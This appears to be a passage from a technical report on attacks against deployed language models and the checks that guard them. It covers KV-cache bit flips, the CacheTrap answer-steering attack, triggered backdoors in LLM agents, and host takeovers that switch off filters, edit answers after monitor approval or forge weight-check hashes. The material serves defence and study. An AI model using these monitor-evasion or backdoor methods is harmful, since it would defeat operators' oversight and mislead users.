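Routine updates can also trigger alarms. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They couldn't tell from the probabilities whether the model or the equipment had changed, and two providers declined to explain. An operator knows when its own updates happen, so it can record new reference values after each one, using weights it has just verified.

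The operator also has to decide which differences are acceptable. For one model in the DiFR tests, switching between two legitimate serving programs changed the outputs about as much as switching from a normal KV cache to an eight-bit one. A threshold loose enough to accept both programs could miss real tampering, while a stricter one would flag a company for changing its software.

If the operator tests every hour, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 88 false alarms a year. A sensible response to an alarm is to check the integrity of the weights, which takes seconds or less on a GPU. If the weights are intact, the operator can look for a fault in the serving software or the cache. Such faults can last a long time. According to Chauvin and colleagues, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went unnoticed for weeks, although they degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

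Accidental hardware faults, such as a random memory error or a defective chip, can change a model's outputs just as an attack can, and the outputs alone don't show the cause. The operator has to fix the model either way because it no longer works as approved, so an alarm triggered by such a fault is false only for someone looking specifically for attackers. None of these studies reports how often accidental faults would trigger an alarm. If the same card fails again after a reload, a defective part is a likely cause, but a persistent attacker on that card would produce the same pattern.

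## Which attacks do both the filters and the weight checks miss?

A filter passes text that looks harmless, and a weight check passes weights that match the approved ones. An attack can get past both by corrupting the KV cache, which is neither text nor weights, by planting a flaw that stays hidden until a particular word appears, or by taking over the machine that runs the filters and checks. Researchers have demonstrated parts of each approach, mostly in software or on small models.

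### A flipped bit in the shared cache

As a model reads a prompt, it computes two lists of numbers for each token in each layer, a key and a value, and keeps both in the KV cache. To produce the next token, each layer uses the keys to decide how much attention $a_t$ to give every token $t$ so far, and then adds up the values $v_t$:

$$o=\sum_t a_t v_t .$$

If a bit flip changes one entry of $v_s$ by $\delta$, the same entry of $o$ changes by $a_s\delta$. The attention weight $a_s$ depends on the user's question, so the same flip can change the answer to one question but not to another.

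Yamamoto and Matsuura tested this in vLLM, which divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens. vLLM hashes the tokens in each block to recognise requests that begin the same way. The hash doesn't cover the stored numbers, so it stays valid if a bit flips in them. vLLM also doesn't rewrite finished blocks, and a block that is reused often can stay cached indefinitely.

The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a system prompt of about 103 tokens, followed by ordinary user questions. In each of 2,400 trials, they flipped one random bit in the shared values and compared the answers before and after. They flipped the bits in software rather than aiming a real memory fault at a cache block. The model always picked the most likely token, and every answer stayed the same in 60 trials without a flip, so the differences came from the flips.

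| Bit flipped | Requests with a changed answer | Trials with incoherent answers (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 19.8% | 0 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 42.7% | 0 |
| Sign bit | 45.9% | 0 |
| Third-highest exponent bit | 56.9% | 24 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 54.2% | 24 |
| Top exponent bit | 91.9% | 127 |

At 13 of the 16 bit positions, fewer than 1% of trials produced incoherent text. The altered answers otherwise read normally. In one, the model suggested labelling an atom "Oxygen" where it had previously suggested "Helium".

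The researchers measured how far the wording and meaning of the answers had moved, but not whether the answers were still correct. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes a value by less than 1%, and ordinary rounding differences on a busy server can also change some answers. The flips were also random, so the study doesn't show that an attacker could choose the new answer.

The evidence is stronger on which requests are affected and for how long. In 120 trials with two groups of requests, bit flips changed answers only for the group that used the corrupted opening text. In another 240 runs on two models, the researchers sent 100 further requests after each flip. The effect didn't fade, and the corrupted block was still in the cache at the end of every run. Flipping the sign bit changed about half of Qwen3-8B's answers. At that rate, a service handling a hypothetical 1,000 such requests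 an hour would send about 500 altered answers an hour until the block left the cache.

System prompts often contain the operator's safety rules, so a bit flip in the prompt might weaken those rules. Yamamoto and Matsuura list this among the questions they haven't explored.

### What a cache checksum can do

The researchers also wrote a defence in about 100 lines of code. It hashes the numbers in each shared block when vLLM completes it, and again whenever a new request reuses it. If the hashes differ, vLLM discards the block and recomputes it from the weights. The defence caught all 120 bit flips in a test and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without flips. A bit that flips just after the check can still affect the current batch of requests, but not later ones.

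The check didn't measurably slow the service, though the test conditions were favourable. The system prompt filled only six shared blocks of 2.25 MiB each. At 0.6 GB/s, the speed assumed earlier for SHA-256 on an ordinary processor, hashing them takes about 24 milliseconds, while a 128-token answer took around nine seconds. A system prompt of 8,000 tokens would fill 500 blocks, and hashing those would add about two seconds to every request. The test machine's processor and GPU also share memory, whereas a separate graphics card would have to copy each block to the host first. A faster hash, or one that runs on the GPU, would reduce the delay.

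The researchers sent the patch to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026. The maintainers declined it because they didn't consider the attack plausible in current deployments. The page-table attacks on GPUs weaken that argument, since they would let an attacker write to the cache directly. The checksum should catch such a write unless the attacker can also change the stored hashes.

### CacheTrap

In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) went further by controlling which answer the model gave. They flipped one bit in the cached values of a single request, in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions or sort questions into categories. Whatever the question, the models picked the attacker's option 97% to 100% of the time. The attack changes neither the prompt nor the weights, and the evidence disappears when the service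 clears the request's cache.

The attacker doesn't need the victim's exact weights. The researchers found suitable bits on a public model, and the same positions worked on fine-tuned versions of it. For one model and one target answer, they found 17 positions that each worked at least 98% of the time. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best of several candidates using the same questions on which they report results.

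Making a model choose option C is much easier than making it write a convincing false paragraph. But some safety components also give one-word answers, such as guard models that label each request "safe" or "unsafe", so a flip in a guard model's cache might make it label a harmful request safe. The paper doesn't test this.

The paper also claims a complete attack through real memory faults on an RTX A6000, but its two descriptions of the flip don't match. The only repeatable flip it locates is in a mantissa bit, and could change the number by at most a quarter. It then reports steering the model by flipping the same number's top exponent bit, which it calls bit 15, but bit 15 is the sign bit in half precision. The researchers may have used other weak memory cells that they don't describe. The software results are convincing, but the hardware claim needs an independent test.

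ECC would correct a single flip like this one. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that earlier GPU attacks worked with ECC on, but Lin and colleagues contradict this in the GPUThor paper. Even GPUThor would need a silent error at exactly the right place in the cache.

The vLLM checksum probably wouldn't catch CacheTrap. It checks shared blocks when a new request reuses them, but CacheTrap corrupts the cached values for the end of one request's prompt while the model is working on that request. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest protecting the cached values of the last few tokens, but they haven't built this defence. Replaying a sample of answers on a trusted copy of the model should reveal the fault, since that copy builds its own cache.

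### Flips that wait for a trigger

Some bit-flip attacks plant a backdoor that a trigger in the input activates, so they involve both a changed weight and a particular input.

In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) did this to image classifiers with only one flip. On average, the classifiers put 99.6% of images with the trigger pattern in the attacker's chosen category, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06 percentage points. Neither the trigger nor the flip did much alone. On one ten-category dataset, the trigger alone succeeded 14% of the time and the flip alone 10%, which is no better than guessing.

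An accuracy test is unlikely to detect a one-bit backdoor. By the formula in the previous section, an operator would need about 2.75 million test images to notice a fall in accuracy from 80% to 79.94%. Retraining the model after the attacker had chosen a bit ruined most of the planned backdoors, but the attacker could still find some that worked almost every time. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a one-flip method for quantised models.

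These counts make the attack look easier than it is on real memory. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that hammering also flips bits the attacker didn't intend to change. These unintended flips differ from chip to chip, so a backdoor that works on one may fail on another. The paper's method takes a chip's full pattern of flips into account. It achieved close to 90% success on three DDR4 chips and kept accuracy above 83%, but only on two small image classifiers. Mapping that pattern beforehand is more realistic on a machine that runs the same model for months.

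Language-model agents give an attacker more places to hide a trigger. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* uses ordinary words such as "sneakers" as triggers, so the attacker can wait for a customer to type one. The researchers flipped up to 50 bits in software and tested six models for each type of attack.

| Where the trigger appears | What the attacker controls | Success rate | Outputs unchanged |
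|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The recommended seller | 93% to 99% | 90% to 100% |
| Material the agent receives midway | The recommended seller | 22% to 94% | 75% to 95% |
| An intermediate step | The tool the agent uses | 67% to 100% | 90% to 98% |

(In the first two rows, the last column covers only requests without the trigger.)

Triggers in the middle of a task worked less well, apparently because the agent reads much more text at that point and the trigger has less influence. But the third type of attack is still hard for an output monitor to detect. The agent might search one shop's site instead of another's, which sends the customer's data to a company the attacker prefers, and still give the same final recommendation. To detect this, an operator would have to notice a shift in which tools the agent calls.

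The paper tested one defence, which assumed that the operator knew exactly which bits the attacker would choose and could make up to 100 of them impossible to flip. Those assumptions favoured the defender, but the attacker still found other bits that worked almost as well. The paper didn't test a weight integrity check. A backdoor made this way should escape only checks that run too early, cover too little of the model, or rely on the model's ordinary behaviour.

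A weight check is less likely to catch the attack in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026), which targets small embedded devices, because the backdoor is already in the approved model. The attacker activates it with an electromagnetic pulse or a brief voltage disturbance. An input filter can't detect this trigger because it never appears in the input. The attacker has to be close to the device, which rules out most data centres but not, for example, street cameras.

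### When the attacker controls the host

Defences also fail if the attacker can change the defence itself. *Rotated Robustness*, for example, assumes in its tests that faults affect only the main weights, not the defence's own stored data. That assumption matters because the GPUBreach and GPUThor attacks both ended with root access to the host.

The root account can normally read and change every program and file on a machine. An attacker who has it can switch off the input filter or send a request straight to the model, so they don't need to disguise the request. They can edit an answer after the output monitor approves it. They can also replace the weight check with a program that always reports success, or update the stored hashes to match the altered weights.

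An operator can watch the card's count of corrected memory errors for signs of an attack, but according to Lin and colleagues, any user's program can read that count, even without root access. An attacker could therefore watch it too and slow down before the count looks suspicious.

Running the defences on a separate computer removes some of these options. The papers on host takeover didn't test these defences, so the following table is based on how each one works.

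| Defence | What root on the model's machine allows | What running it on a separate machine preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Switching it off | Blocks harmful requests from the public, but not those the attacker enters locally |
| Output monitor | Editing answers after approval | Reads every answer that passes through it |
| Linear probe | Changing its formula or score | Very little, because the activations still come from the compromised machine |
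| Weight check | Reporting a false result | Little, if the compromised machine supplies the hashes |
| Canary prompts | Changing the recorded results | Honest scoring, but the attacker can answer canaries from a clean copy |
| Replay on a trusted copy | Changing the record of answers | An independent result, if another machine records the requests and answers |

A second GPU in the same server isn't separate enough, because root access to the server gives an attacker access to both cards. A separate machine needs its own administrator accounts, or a stolen password could let an attacker into both machines.

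An output monitor on separate hardware is useful only if every answer has to pass through it. The operator should therefore control outgoing connections from a third system, such as a network firewall, so that the compromised server can't send answers by another route. The attacker could still disguise harmful text to get it past the monitor. This is easier than in an ordinary jailbreak, because the attacker can encode a finished answer with normal software instead of having to get the model to encode it.

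A compromised server can still pass a weight check run from a separate machine if the check relies on a hash that the server calculates. The server can hash an untouched copy of the weights on its disk while it serves the altered model. Replay avoids this problem because the trusted machine reruns requests with its own copy of the weights. But replaying a small sample can easily miss a single forbidden answer, and replay doesn't stop an attacker with root access from reading customers' conversations.

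### Encrypted machines and start-up reports

Confidential computing is meant to protect a program from the host it runs on. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so even the host's root account can't read it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for CPUs, and NVIDIA has offered a similar mode on data-centre GPUs since the H100.

The H100's confidential computing mode encrypts data moving between the protected virtual machine and the GPU, but not data in the GPU's own memory, which it protects with access rules instead. A bit flip in that memory would still change a weight. The mode does make such flips harder to cause, because it normally gives the whole GPU to one virtual machine, leaving no other tenant on the card to hammer its memory.

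Encryption gives more protection to a model that the service has temporarily moved to the host's memory. These systems encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, and changing one encrypted bit scrambles the whole block when the processor decrypts it. A block holds eight half-precision weights. If their bits become random, the chance that at least one top exponent bit is 1 is

$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^8\approx 99.6\% .$$

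That weight would then have a magnitude of at least 2 or not be a usable number. An attacker could still damage the model this way, but could hardly make the precise changes needed to remove its refusals. Some processors also store an authentication code with the encrypted data, which would expose the change.

Remote attestation lets a remote user check what a protected machine is running. The chip signs a report containing hashes of the firmware and software that started the virtual machine, and the user compares them with the expected values before sending any data. An operator can include the model in the report by having the start-up software hash the model file.

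An attestation report mainly describes what the machine loaded. The chip doesn't keep rereading the weights or the cache, so a report requested a day later would contain the same start-up hashes even if a bit had since flipped. Software can add new measurements while it runs, but an attacker who controls that software can leave the change out. Attestation is good evidence that the machine loaded the right model, but it would miss every cache and weight flip described above.

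Confidential computing is more useful against an attacker who has taken over the host but is outside the protected virtual machine, because that attacker can't reach the filters and monitors inside. It is less useful if the attacker's program is already inside, because the GPU's driver runs there too. GPUBreach gained root access by attacking the driver, and a similar attack could give the attacker control of the protected machine without changing its start-up report. Neither GPUBreach nor GPUThor tested this, because both used the RTX A6000, which has no confidential mode.

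Confidential computing is also meant to protect customers from the company that owns the servers. In 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks that undermine this protection: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses a small circuit between the processor and its memory, and the equipment costs about $50 to $1,000. Battering RAM behaves normally while the machine starts and interferes only after that, so start-up checks don't detect it. TEE.fail extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD servers, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. With such keys, the researchers could make a program appear to be using NVIDIA's confidential mode when it wasn't.

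These attacks require someone to open the server, which a customer renting time on a GPU can't do. They matter much more to a customer who wants proof that a hosting company is running the approved model, because the company's staff can reach the hardware. A stolen signing key also lets its holder forge reports from other computers until the manufacturer revokes the key. Chip makers generally exclude such physical attacks from what they promise to prevent, so the customer still has to trust whoever controls the building. If the model's weights are public, the customer can at least check some of the answers by running the model on their own computer.
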